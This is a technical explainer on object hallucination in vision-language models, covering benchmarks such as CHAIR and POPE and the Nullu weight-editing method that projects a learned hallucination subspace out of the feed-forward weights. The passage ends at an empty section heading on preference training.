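# Weight editing to suppress object hallucination in vision-language models

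## Object hallucination and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives an image and answers in text. VLMs caption photographs, answer questions about scenes, and describe pictures to people who cannot see them. They sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture, or answer "yes" when asked whether such an object is there, which researchers call object hallucination. One family of remedies edits some of the model's weights (its stored numbers) once, by direct calculation. This requires no further training and does not change how the model is run. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed, in *Nullu*, the edit that several 2026 methods build on.

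### From an image and a prompt to a sentence

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides a VLM into a vision encoder, a language model, and a network that aligns the two, which many papers call the connector. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. The connector, a single matrix in some models and a small network in others, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The resulting image tokens join the text tokens of the user's prompt (words or pieces of words) in one sequence. The language model processes both kinds with the same layers.

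That machinery is a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that much of this research uses. Every token has a running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to through two operations.

An attention layer carries information from one token to another. For each pair of tokens, with vectors x_i and x_j, it computes a score. In *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) write this score as x_iᵀ M x_j, where M is the product of the query and key weight matrices. The higher the score, the more of token j's content flows into token i's vector. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrices.

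The feed-forward weights then work on each token separately. One matrix widens the vector, a simple non-linear function damps some of its entries, and another matrix brings it back to its old width. Leaving out some rescaling, and an extra matrix that many models have, a layer does this to the running vector h:

h ← h + attention(h, earlier tokens)

h ← h + W_down · σ(W_up · h)

After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a stored vector for each entry in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities for the next token. A decoding rule then picks the next token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token, while beam search keeps a few candidate sentences and chooses among them later. The model adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process, so each new token depends on the image, the prompt, and everything the model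 has already written, including any mistakes.

Li and colleagues describe training as usually having three steps. Developers first train the vision encoder on images and the language model on text, separately. They then align the two using captioned images, and finally fine-tune the combined model on instructions about particular images. The language model has therefore learned a great deal about which words go together before it receives any images.

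### An invented room, and a suspected cause

Yang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for a detailed description of a painting of a dog in Renaissance dress, in the style of the Mona Lisa. The model's description put the dog in a chair and added a dining table with a bowl on it, another chair, a clock on the wall and a person in the background, probably looking at the painting. None of these is in the picture, but they fit together in a room, and once the text contains a chair, a dining table is a likely continuation.

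Researchers suspect that object hallucination comes from the language prior, the language model's tendency to name objects that usually occur together, whatever the image shows. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, looked for this tendency with two auxiliary models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a captioning system described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image-only model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model's first guess was "fork". Across variants of one captioning system, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text-only model's guesses. Hallucinated objects also appeared late in the caption, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word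 sentence.

Those systems were small by present standards, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in four VLMs from 2023. They used MSCOCO (COCO for short), a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked objects from 80 classes. Between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most frequent classes. In images that contained a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten classes that most often appear with dining tables.

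This correlation fits a language prior, but a model could also over-report common objects because its vision encoder mistakes a vague shape for something familiar. Rohrbach and colleagues name visual misclassification as the other main suspected cause. Weakening the prior's word associations does not help when the encoder represents a scooter as a motorcycle. Tiwari and colleagues say the prior supports fluent text but does harm when it overrides the image, so removing it entirely would probably make the text less fluent.

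Remedies for object hallucination fall into four kinds. Further training makes good answers more probable by showing the model more examples, often pairs of good and bad answers. Changed decoding alters how the next token is chosen without changing the weights. One such method also runs the model on a distorted copy of the image and discounts the words that copy makes likely. Shifting hidden states at run time adds a fixed direction to the residual stream while the model writes. Weight editing calculates a change to the stored matrices once and saves the result, so it needs no training run and no extra computation for each token.

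### Counting invented objects in captions

No single test of faithfulness to the image has become standard, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, observes, and papers therefore report several. The oldest in common use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has two forms, and lower is better in both:

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

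CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

To compute them, a program splits each caption into words, makes plurals singular, and maps synonyms to the 80 COCO classes, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The program then compares the result with a list of objects in the image, drawn from both the annotators' object labels and captions that people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone inflated the hallucination rate. The labels mark a "dining table" but not a coffee table, which people also call a table, while human captions leave out much of what is visible.

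Three short captions, made up for illustration, show the arithmetic.

| Caption | Objects in the image | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman talks on a cell phone, sitting on a bench. | person, cell phone | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| A dog sleeps on a couch. | dog, couch | dog, couch | none |
| A quiet corner of a home in the morning. | bowl, dining table | none | none |

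One of the three captions contains an invented object, so CHAIR_S is 33%. One of the five objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIR_I is 20%. The last caption names no objects, so it adds no errors to either score. Suppose the model replaces its first caption with "A calm moment outdoors." Both scores drop to zero, the best possible value, but recall, the share of objects present in the images that the captions mention, falls from four out of six to two out of six.

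A method can therefore lower CHAIR by making the model say less. For this reason, *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting F1, which combines precision and recall, alongside CHAIR. Many papers instead report BLEU, which counts how many of a caption's short runs of words also occur in human captions of the image, with a penalty for brevity. BLEU is a weak safeguard because overlap scores reward a caption for what it shares with the human captions, and one wrong noun may barely lower them. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a caption with an invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a related metric, while a correct caption of the same photograph scored 0.54.

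CHAIR scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues prompted LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. When they prompted it for "a brief description", 62.7% did, and the average length rose from 64 to 91 words. The prompt can also change how models rank. LLaVA had a slightly lower CHAIR_I than MultiModal-GPT with the first prompt and a slightly higher one with the second. Length limits also differ between papers. Yang and colleagues stop captions at 64 tokens and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) stops them at 512, so CHAIR scores from the two papers can't be compared.

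The metric counts only invented objects from the 80 classes, so it misses an invented candle or waterfall. It also does not cover a wrong colour, a wrong number of dogs, or a cup described as on the left when it is on the right.

### Asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid parsing captions and to keep caption length from affecting the results. The model answers yes or no to questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways. Random questions sample from all the classes missing from the image. Popular questions use the missing classes that are most frequent in the whole collection. Adversarial questions use the missing classes that most often occur with the objects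 in the image, which makes them the most direct probe of the language prior. Each method gives 3,000 questions, and the questions about present objects are the same in all three.

Papers report accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct), recall (the share of present objects that the model says are there) and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 can be misleading when a model answers yes too often. On Li and colleagues' random questions, MultiModal-GPT said yes to every object that was present and nearly every object that was absent. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, but its F1 was 66.7%, the score a model would get by always answering yes.

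POPE's answer key contains errors. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check the labels for all 500 images. Among the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Typical errors included a scooter labeled as a motorcycle, parsley labeled as broccoli, and unlabeled people in the background. With the corrected key, which also drops the ambiguous cases, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth among 17 models by average F1, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. On the random questions, the number of false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models, because some hallucinations had matched wrong labels in the old key.

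The label errors systematically bias comparisons. A model that becomes more cautious and stops identifying the scooter as a motorcycle loses recall under the original labels, although its new answer is right. A small drop in recall or a small gain in F1 on the original POPE can therefore be partly an artefact. Scores also have little room to improve. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models get more than 90% of both kinds of question right, and *DASH* (2025) calls the benchmark saturated because label noise accounts for so many of the remaining false positives.

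OPOPE, the offline form of POPE, puts no questions to the model. It asks for a description and then checks which of the same six objects the text mentions. Yang and colleagues took it over from HALC, a decoding method. A description that leaves out a chair has not denied that there is one, so recall means less here, and OPOPE gives it very little weight by using the F-beta score with β = 0.2:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

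Recall has little effect on OPOPE's F-beta score. Unedited LLaVA-1.5, with greedy decoding on the random questions, had a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 64.1%, which gives an F-beta of 96.4%, compared with an ordinary F1 of about 78%. If recall fell by half and precision stayed the same, F-beta would still be about 91%. Like CHAIR, OPOPE therefore barely penalizes a model for mentioning fewer objects.

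### Checks on general ability

Two broader tests check whether an edit that reduces hallucination has damaged other skills. One of them, MME, has fourteen tasks, ten on perception (such as colours, positions, posters and printed text) and four on reasoning (such as arithmetic and translation). Each image comes with two yes-or-no questions. A task's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images for which both answers are correct, so the maximum is 200 (*Mask What Matters*, 2026). Four of the perception tasks (existence, count, position and colour) often serve as a hallucination test on their own. MME never asks for a description, so it cannot show whether an edit has made descriptions less detailed.

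LLaVA-Bench tests free-text answers using 24 images with questions and detailed descriptions written by people. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V, a commercial VLM from OpenAI, compare the answers of two models and rate each from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for detail, with instructions to ignore invented content when rating detail. This method can catch errors outside the COCO classes. But GPT-4V is a VLM too and can hallucinate when judging, and 24 images is a small sample.

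### How common it still is

Using the corrected POPE labels, Neuhaus and Hein found in 2025 that the 17 open models they tested answered "yes" to between 3% and 21% of the questions about absent objects, averaged over the three kinds of question. PaliGemma2-3B had the lowest rate but missed a tenth of the objects that were present, while InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had the highest rate and missed almost none.

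Tiwari and colleagues measured CHAIR_S, the share of captions with at least one invented object, for three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters before editing them. It was 31% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 34% for both InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. These figures are rough, because the same measurements give a CHAIR_I of 63% to 65%, which is hard to reconcile with the usual definitions. Even if every object in Qwen's hallucinated captions were invented, those captions would have to name at least four times as many objects each as the others. The scoring may differ from the standard method. The rates also don't show that models have got worse since 2018, when Rohrbach and colleagues found invented objects in 7% to 18% of captions, because those captions were about nine words long and gave a model far fewer chances to go wrong.

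## Finding a hallucination subspace and removing it from the weights

In Nullu, Yang and colleagues run a VLM on the same image twice, once with a true caption and once with a caption that names objects the image does not contain, and record the hidden states each time. If invented objects shift those states in much the same way from image to image, a few directions will account for most of the shift. These directions form the hallucination subspace, which Yang and colleagues call the HalluSpace. They then project these directions out of the feed-forward weights in the upper half of the language model. The projection comes from ProFS, an earlier weight edit that Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) used to reduce toxic text in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*.

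### Writing the errors into true captions

The comparison needs contrast pairs, each made of one image and two captions, one truthful and one with hallucinated objects added. Yang and colleagues took theirs from LURE, a method that Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. LURE trains a second VLM to remove errors from finished descriptions. Training it required descriptions with realistic mistakes, so Zhou and colleagues first studied when VLMs make them. They identified three factors, which were co-occurrence, uncertainty and position.

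The co-occurrence score for two objects is the number of descriptions that mention both, divided by the sum of the counts for each object. If 100 descriptions mention a fork, 200 mention a plate and 60 mention both, the pair scores 60 ÷ 300, or 0.2. A caption's score is the sum of these values for each hallucinated object paired with every other object in the caption. Captions with hallucinations scored higher than captions without, but this is weak evidence because the formula, as written, gives zero to any caption with no hallucinated objects.

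Uncertainty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the object's word. A word chosen at p = 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one chosen at p = 0.1 scores about 2.3. Most hallucinated objects had high uncertainty. Position is the word's place in the description divided by the description's length. Hallucinated objects clustered towards the end, as Rohrbach and colleagues had found in much shorter captions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that early mistakes accumulate and make the later text less faithful to the image.

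They then gave accurate descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and prompted it to write hallucinated versions. GPT-3.5 proposed the objects most likely to appear in such a scene, so a description of pasta on a plate might gain a fork and a napkin. Zhou and colleagues preferred this to counting which objects appear together in a particular dataset, because those counts might be biased. A separate string-matching step replaced the names of uncertain objects, and of objects near the end of the description, with a placeholder tag for "I don't know". The tag prompts the reviser to check the image again and either fill in a better object or drop it.

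There is some evidence that these artificial errors resemble real ones. On captions from MiniGPT-4, another open VLM, the trained reviser lowered CHAIR_S from 26.8% to 19.7%. When Zhou and colleagues left out any one of the three factors, CHAIR_S was between 21.2% and 22.6%, so each factor contributed something. When they instead fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 directly on the reviser's training data, CHAIR_S rose to 31.0%, so the pairs were useful for teaching correction but not as ordinary extra training data.

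The files that Zhou, Cui and colleagues released contain 5,000 pairs. The images come from COCO's 2014 training set, and the truthful captions are detailed descriptions from LLaVA-Instruct-150K. One version of the files has placeholder tags in the hallucinated captions and the other does not. Yang and colleagues do not specify which they used, but they describe the hallucinated caption as the true one with its objects swapped for the most likely hallucinated ones, which fits the version without tags better. With the tagged version, the method could pick up the tags instead of the hallucination, because the tags would also be a regular difference between hallucinated and truthful captions.

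The pairs of truthful and hallucinated captions are an indirect guide to a model's own errors. GPT-3.5 wrote the false objects and the VLM only reads them, so its hidden states may differ from those it would have when producing a false object itself. The truthful captions come from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which LLaVA's developers compiled to train LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5 may therefore have seen them in training, and part of the measured difference could come from its familiarity with the truthful caption in each pair.

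### From two captions to one row of numbers

For each pair, the VLM processes the image once with the hallucinated caption and once with the truthful one. At each layer ℓ, every token has a vector of D numbers (D = 4,096 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). Yang and colleagues average these vectors over the tokens to get one vector per caption at each layer. They call this vector x⁺ for the hallucinated caption and x⁻ for the truthful one.

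With N pairs, the x⁺ vectors form the rows of a matrix X⁺ and the x⁻ vectors form the rows of X⁻. Both matrices have N rows and D columns. The difference matrix is

E = X⁺ − X⁻

Each row of E is the change in the hidden state when a false version replaces one true caption. If Yang and colleagues used the whole LURE file, E has 5,000 rows and 4,096 columns at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two inputs share, namely the image and most of the words. Averaging makes it possible to subtract captions of different lengths, whose tokens do not line up one to one. It also brings in an effect that has nothing to do with truth. Suppose the hallucinated caption is simply the truthful one with m extra tokens at the end. Let n be the number of tokens in the truthful input and a the average vector of the added tokens. Each token's vector depends only on itself and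 earlier tokens, so the first n vectors stay the same, and

x⁺ − x⁻ = m ÷ (n + m) × (a − x⁻)

The difference therefore measures how the added words differ from the average token in the input, whether those words are true or false. If the average includes the image tokens, of which LLaVA-1.5 has 576, then x⁻ mostly reflects image tokens. Any added phrase would then push the difference in the direction that runs from image-like to text-like vectors. Replacing one object's name with another of the same length avoids this, but GPT-3.5 was instructed to add objects for LURE. Pairs in which the second caption gains objects that are in the image would show how much of E comes from the extra words alone.

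### Singular value decomposition

The next step is to find what the rows of E have in common. Each row can be pictured as an arrow from a central point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) first finds the line through that point for which the squared lengths of the arrows' shadows on the line have the largest sum. It then finds the best line at right angles to the first, then the best line at right angles to both, and so on.

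In symbols,

E = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V, called the right singular vectors, are unit vectors along these lines. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, the square roots of the totals, from largest to smallest. U records how strongly each pair follows each direction. Nullu keeps only the first k columns of V, and from here on V means this D × k matrix.

This helps because the parts of the shift specific to each added object, such as a fork in one caption and a surfboard in another, point in different directions, while any part that most pairs share adds up along one line. Yang and colleagues treat the leading directions as the ones that trigger hallucinated descriptions, although the SVD only shows that the two sets of captions differ most along them.

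Two made-up pairs in a two-dimensional space show the calculation. Let their differences be (3, 4) and (6, 8), so that

E = [3 4; 6 8]

Both arrows lie on the same line. The arrow (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The arrows' shadows on this line are their full lengths, 5 and 10. The squares of these lengths add up to 25 + 100 = 125, so the first singular value is √125, or about 11.2. The second singular value is zero because no part of either arrow lies off the line.

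Suppose there is a third pair with the difference (4, −3), which has length 5 and is at right angles to the others. The first direction is still (0.6, 0.8), with a total of 125, and the second is (0.8, −0.6), with a total of 25. With k = 1, the method uses only the first direction, so the third pair has no effect. With k = 2, it uses both directions, and because this space has only two dimensions, the edit would remove everything.

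Squaring gives large differences extra weight. The arrow (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4) but contributes four times as much to the total, so a few pairs with unusually large shifts can determine the direction. Squaring also discards the sign. A pair with the difference (−3, −4) gives the same line as (3, 4), so V doesn't indicate which way along the line leads towards hallucination.

Yang and colleagues call this step principal component analysis, which ordinarily subtracts the average row from every row first, but in their equations they apply the SVD to E without this subtraction. This suits their purpose because if every pair shifted by exactly the same amount, subtracting the average would leave only zeros, while the plain SVD would find the common shift. ProFS includes a safeguard that is missing from Nullu's equations. It first removes the direction of the average non-toxic sentence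 from the differences, so that the edit spares common words.

### Changing the weights

With V in hand, the edit is one matrix multiplication per layer:

W_ed = (I − VVᵀ) W

W is the original feed-forward matrix, W_ed is its replacement, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by VVᵀ gives the part of it that lies in the span of V's columns, so multiplying by I − VVᵀ removes that part.

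Take the single direction v = (0.6, 0.8) from the example, and suppose a layer's output is (1, 2). Its component along v is

1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2

The part to remove is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), which leaves

(1, 2) − (1.32, 1.76) = (−0.32, 0.24)

The component of the new vector along v is −0.32 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0. The same calculation as a matrix is

I − vvᵀ = [0.64 −0.48; −0.48 0.36]

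and multiplying (1, 2) by this matrix gives (−0.32, 0.24) directly. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Supplementary materials for Nullu*, prove the general case in one line. For any vector m, vᵀ(I − vvᵀ)m = vᵀm − (vᵀv)vᵀm, and this is zero because v has length 1 and so vᵀv = 1. The vectors with no component along V make up what mathematicians call a null space, hence the name Nullu.

In the example, the output's length falls sharply, from about 2.2 to 0.4, because the edit removes one of only two directions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the edit removes four of 4,096 directions, leaving most of the space untouched. It could still do harm, since a lot of useful information can lie along a few directions.

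The projection also differs from subtracting a fixed vector from every hidden state while the model runs, which moves all of them by the same amount, including those with no component along v. The projection removes 2.2 units from the output (1, 2), nothing from an output perpendicular to v, and a negative amount from an output with a negative component along v.

The projection can also be built into the weights permanently. If a is the vector that enters the matrix W, projecting the output would mean calculating (I − VVᵀ)(Wa) for every token. Matrix multiplication is associative, so this equals ((I − VVᵀ)W)a. Yang and colleagues calculate (I − VVᵀ)W once and save it in place of W. The new matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the edit adds no weights or operations to the model.

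Each edited layer has its own V, computed from that layer's hidden states. Yang and colleagues' algorithm extracts the hidden states and edits the matrix within a single loop over the layers, so it is unclear whether the states for layer 17 come from the original model or from one whose layer 16 has already been edited. If they come from the original, each caption needs only one pass through the model, or 10,000 in total for the 5,000 pairs.

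### What the layer reads or what it writes

The formula for W_ed has two possible meanings, depending on whether vectors are written as columns or rows. If they are columns, the edited layer computes (I − VVᵀ)Wx, so the projection acts on the output of W. If they are rows, it computes x(I − VVᵀ)W, so the projection acts on the input to W. Yang and colleagues use rows to explain how the edit works, then columns a few lines later to compare it with preference training.

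A feed-forward block reads the running vector through W_up and writes back to it through W_down. A write-side edit changes W_down so that the block can't add anything along V. A read-side edit changes W_up so that the block doesn't respond to anything along V, though it can still write along V in response to other input.

A toy layer makes the difference visible. Its only matrix swaps the two numbers in a vector, and v is again (0.6, 0.8).

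| | Output for input (2, 1) | Output for input (0.6, 0.8), which is v itself |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 2) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Projection on what the layer writes | (−0.32, 0.24) | (0.22, −0.17) |
| Projection on what the layer reads | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |

After the write-side edit, neither output has a component along v, but the layer still responds when its input is v. The layer no longer responds to v after the read-side edit, but its output for (2, 1) still has a component of 0.28 along v, down from 2.2 without an edit.

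Neither edit removes the running vector's component along v. A layer adds its output to what is already there, so anything that earlier layers or the attention layers wrote along v stays. If the running vector is (3, 4), its component along v is 5, and it is still 5 after the write-side edited layer adds (−0.32, 0.24). Yang and colleagues also projected the hidden features directly while the model was running, just before a word it would have hallucinated, and in their example the model produced the correct "mountain" instead of "person". This projection removes more than a change to the feed-forward weights can, so the result is only indirect evidence about the saved edit.

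*Nullu* mostly describes the projection as acting on the read side, meaning the input to the weights. In the abstract, Yang and colleagues write that "input features will be projected" into the null space, and a figure caption repeats the idea. Their derivation uses x(I − VVᵀ)W, which applies the projection to the input x before multiplying by W.

Yang and colleagues say that they edit the weights of the feed-forward block, but they don't name the matrix. The method's origin suggests that it is the second one (W_down here), because Uppaal and colleagues apply the same formula to that matrix in ProFS. They follow earlier work in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies the associated concepts, which makes the second the natural place to remove a concept.

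The structure of these models also suggests that *Nullu* edits the write side. In LLaVA-1.5's language model, W_up and one other feed-forward matrix both read the running vector. A read-side edit would have to change both, since otherwise the block could still respond to V through the unedited one. Only one feed-forward matrix writes to the running vector, which matches the single W per layer in *Nullu*'s formula. The matrix shapes fit too. PyTorch, the standard library for such models, stores a matrix with one row per output, so W_down in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 rows and a 4,096 × 4,096 projection can multiply it from the left, as in the formula. W_up has 11,008 rows, so the same multiplication would be impossible without transposing it.

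There is also a mismatch on the read side, because the block reads a copy of the running vector in which each number has been rescaled. A direction measured in the running vector would generally point somewhere slightly different in that copy, so removing the measured direction there would not remove quite the same thing. On the write side, the output goes straight into the running vector without rescaling.

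The write-side reading is therefore more likely, even though the abstract suggests the opposite. The equations don't determine which reading is correct, so anyone who reimplements Nullu should check which matrix the released code changes.

### Settings and speed

Yang and colleagues edit the last 16 of the 32 layers in all three models they test. They give the range as 16 to 32, but in their supplement it appears as the Python expression range(16, 32), which means layers 16 to 31, counting from zero. The rank k, the number of directions removed at each layer, differs between models. They chose both the layers and the rank by trying several values. The table also gives the number of beams (candidate sentences) in beam search.

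| Model | k for CHAIR | k for POPE | Beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 32 | 16 | 1 |

The edit to mPLUG-Owl2, a third open VLM, has rank 32 for caption tests and rank 16 for yes/no questions, so the model's CHAIR and POPE results come from two different sets of weights. SVD ranks the directions, so if both edits start from the same pairs, the 32 directions removed for captions include the 16 removed for questions. Someone who wanted a single edited mPLUG-Owl2 for both uses would have to choose one version and could not expect it to match both published scores.

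Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 with Nullu ran as fast as the original model with greedy decoding on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. It ran seven times as fast as OPERA, a method that changes decoding, and more than ten times as fast as HALC.

The edited LLaVA-1.5 reportedly matches the speed of greedy decoding, which is hard to reconcile with the three beams in the table, because extending three candidate sentences instead of one should take more computation per word. The speed test may have used a single beam. If so, the published speed and CHAIR score come from different decoding settings, and a user who wants that CHAIR score would have to accept the slower speed of beam search.

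## What the projection does mathematically and what it assumes

Subtracting the hidden states of a true caption from those of a false one always leaves some difference, but that difference doesn't necessarily represent hallucination. Yang and colleagues justify interpreting it that way with a factor model, which describes each hidden state as a sum of a few underlying parts. They adapted the factor model from Uppaal and colleagues and took the projection from the same group's toxicity edit, ProFS.

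### Hidden states as sums

In the factor model, a hidden state f has three parts:

f = t + h + u

Here t is truthful content, h is hallucinated content and u is noise, meaning whatever else varies from input to input. *Nullu* writes t as f̂B̂ and h as f̃B̃. The rows of B̂ and B̃ are fixed directions, and f̂ and f̃ give the amount of each direction in a particular input.

For one contrast pair, Yang and colleagues assume that the truthful caption has no hallucinated part and that the two captions share the same t:

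f⁻ = t + u⁻

f⁺ = t + h + u⁺

f⁺ − f⁻ = h + (u⁺ − u⁻)

Subtraction cancels the truthful part, so without noise every row of the difference matrix E would be a mixture of hallucinated directions. The SVD would then recover exactly the space they span, provided k is right and the pairs mix the directions in different proportions. If every false caption raised two directions by equal amounts, E would contain only their sum, and the SVD would return one direction instead of two.

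Projecting the hidden state then gives

f(I − VVᵀ) = t(I − VVᵀ) + h(I − VVᵀ) + u(I − VVᵀ)

If V spans the hallucinated directions, the projection removes the hallucinated part h completely. It leaves the truthful part t unchanged only if t has no component along V. Yang and colleagues' version of this equation attributes everything the projection removes to h and leaves t whole. The algebra doesn't justify that, because the projection removes whatever lies along V, whether it came from h or t. Their conclusion holds only if the truthful and hallucinated directions are perpendicular, and neither the subtraction nor the SVD makes them so.

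### When the truthful parts differ

If the false caption replaces "bowl" with "fork", it gains invented content, h, and loses truthful content, s, so the difference between the false and true captions is h − s. The SVD ignores signs, so it finds the direction between the real bowl and the invented fork, and removing that direction weakens both. Extra words, even true ones, also prevent the captions' shared content from cancelling cleanly.

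ProFS provides some evidence about how well the shared content cancels. Uppaal and colleagues took 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text and looked up the vocabulary words closest to each direction in layer 14 of GPT-2, a small language model. The top two directions matched swear words. The third matched words such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth matched "nation", "globalization" and "empire". These ordinary topics should have cancelled if both texts in each pair had the same content.

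The cancellation probably works better for Nullu because its paired captions describe the same image and share much of their wording, while the toxic and non-toxic texts often share only their opening words. The choice of k still matters, since in the GPT-2 result a rank of two would remove mostly toxic directions, and a rank of four would also remove two directions for general topics.

### When the noise has a direction

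Yang and colleagues argue that the noise averages to approximately zero over the whole dataset. But the SVD adds up squared lengths instead of averaging the rows, so positive and negative noise don't cancel.

Suppose the hallucinated part of every pair is (1, 0), and the noise alternates between (0, 3) and (0, −3). The two differences are then (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their squared components sum to 1 + 1 = 2 along the first axis and 9 + 9 = 18 along the second, so the SVD ranks (0, 1) first, which is pure noise. A plain average of the two differences would give (1, 0), the correct direction, because the noise averages to zero.

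Noise does less damage when it is equally strong in every direction, because it then adds about the same amount to every total and leaves their order unchanged. Uppaal and colleagues give a bound for the error in the recovered subspace:

error ≤ C × (size of the noise matrix) ÷ (kth singular value of the signal matrix)

The error is the greatest length a unit vector can have after multiplication by the difference between the estimated and true projection matrices. It is zero when the subspaces match. C is a constant that depends on k.

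For one hallucinated direction and independent noise in every entry, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√D, where N is the number of pairs and D is the width of the hidden state. This assumes the signal is about as strong as the noise in a typical entry. With 5,000 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the sum is about 0.03, so random noise should be a minor problem. The bound does not cover systematic effects, such as a variable amount of added text, and adding pairs would only make the estimate of those effects more precise, not remove them.

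### When truth and hallucination overlap

Take v = (0.6, 0.8) as the hallucinated direction, and suppose a truthful feature is (5, 0). Its component along v is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the projection removes 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves

(5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4)

The feature has lost 36% of its strength along its original direction and gained a component of −2.4 that was absent from the truthful content. If the hallucinated direction had been (0, 1), the projection would have left (5, 0) unchanged. In general, the share lost along the original direction is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, here 0.6² = 0.36.

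In a wide model, unrelated directions hardly overlap. The average squared cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions is 1/4,096, so removing four of them would take away about 0.1% of a typical unrelated feature's squared length. Related features are more at risk. The model uses the same word for a hallucinated fork and a real one, and it may represent both along much the same direction. An edit that makes the model less likely to mention a fork that isn't in the image could then also make it less likely to mention one that is.

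Uppaal and colleagues tested for the equivalent risk with toxic text. They gave an edited version of the language model Mistral-7B harmless prompts that contained toxic words, and found that it could still handle the concepts. This is encouraging, but the result comes from example prompts. Toxic vocabulary may also be easier to separate from ordinary language than false objects are from true ones, because the forks, chairs and people mentioned in captions are usually in the image.

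### ProFS and the missing step

ProFS has one step that protects a useful direction from this kind of overlap. Its factor model contains a term that Nullu's lacks:

toxic text: x⁺ = a⁺μ + toxic part + context + noise

non-toxic text: x⁻ = a⁻μ + context + noise

The vector μ is the average hidden state of the non-toxic texts. In GPT-2 it matches commas, "the", "and" and other very frequent tokens. The numbers a⁺ and a⁻ are the amounts of μ in each text, and if they differ, subtraction leaves (a⁺ − a⁻)μ in the difference. Uppaal and colleagues therefore remove μ before the SVD, a step they call centring:

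T = (X⁺ − X⁻)(I − μμᵀ ÷ ‖μ‖²)

Every row of T is perpendicular to μ, so every direction with a non-zero singular value is too. Removing those directions cannot change the component along μ.

This protection also preserves the part of toxicity that lies along μ. If μ points along (1, 0) and the toxic difference is (3, 4), centring turns the difference into (0, 4), and the SVD returns (0, 1). The projection now leaves the useful feature (5, 0) intact, but it only reduces the toxic vector (3, 4) to (3, 0).

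Uppaal and colleagues tested the step on the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They prompted it with text openings known to lead to toxic continuations and scored what it wrote with a toxicity classifier. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

| GPT-2 | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| ProFS with centring | 26.8% | 32.5 |
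| ProFS without centring | 9.9% | 94.9 |

Without centring, the edit got a much better toxicity score, but the model wrote nonsense, so choosing by toxicity alone would have meant choosing the broken version.

Yang and colleagues drop the centring but keep the other steps. They set the rank by trial alone, while Uppaal and colleagues start with a statistical estimate and refine it by cross-validation, testing candidate values on data held out from the fit. ProFS ultimately used two directions for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models.

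LLaVA-1.5 still writes fluent descriptions after Nullu, so omitting the centring step evidently did not break it. This may be because Nullu's paired captions have nearly the same wording and so should contain nearly the same amount of μ. But "in" is among the words that match Nullu's directions in several late layers, so the removed subspace may include some of what the model uses to produce common words. Adding the centring step and measuring again would show how much leaving it out affects the results.

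### The comparison with preference training

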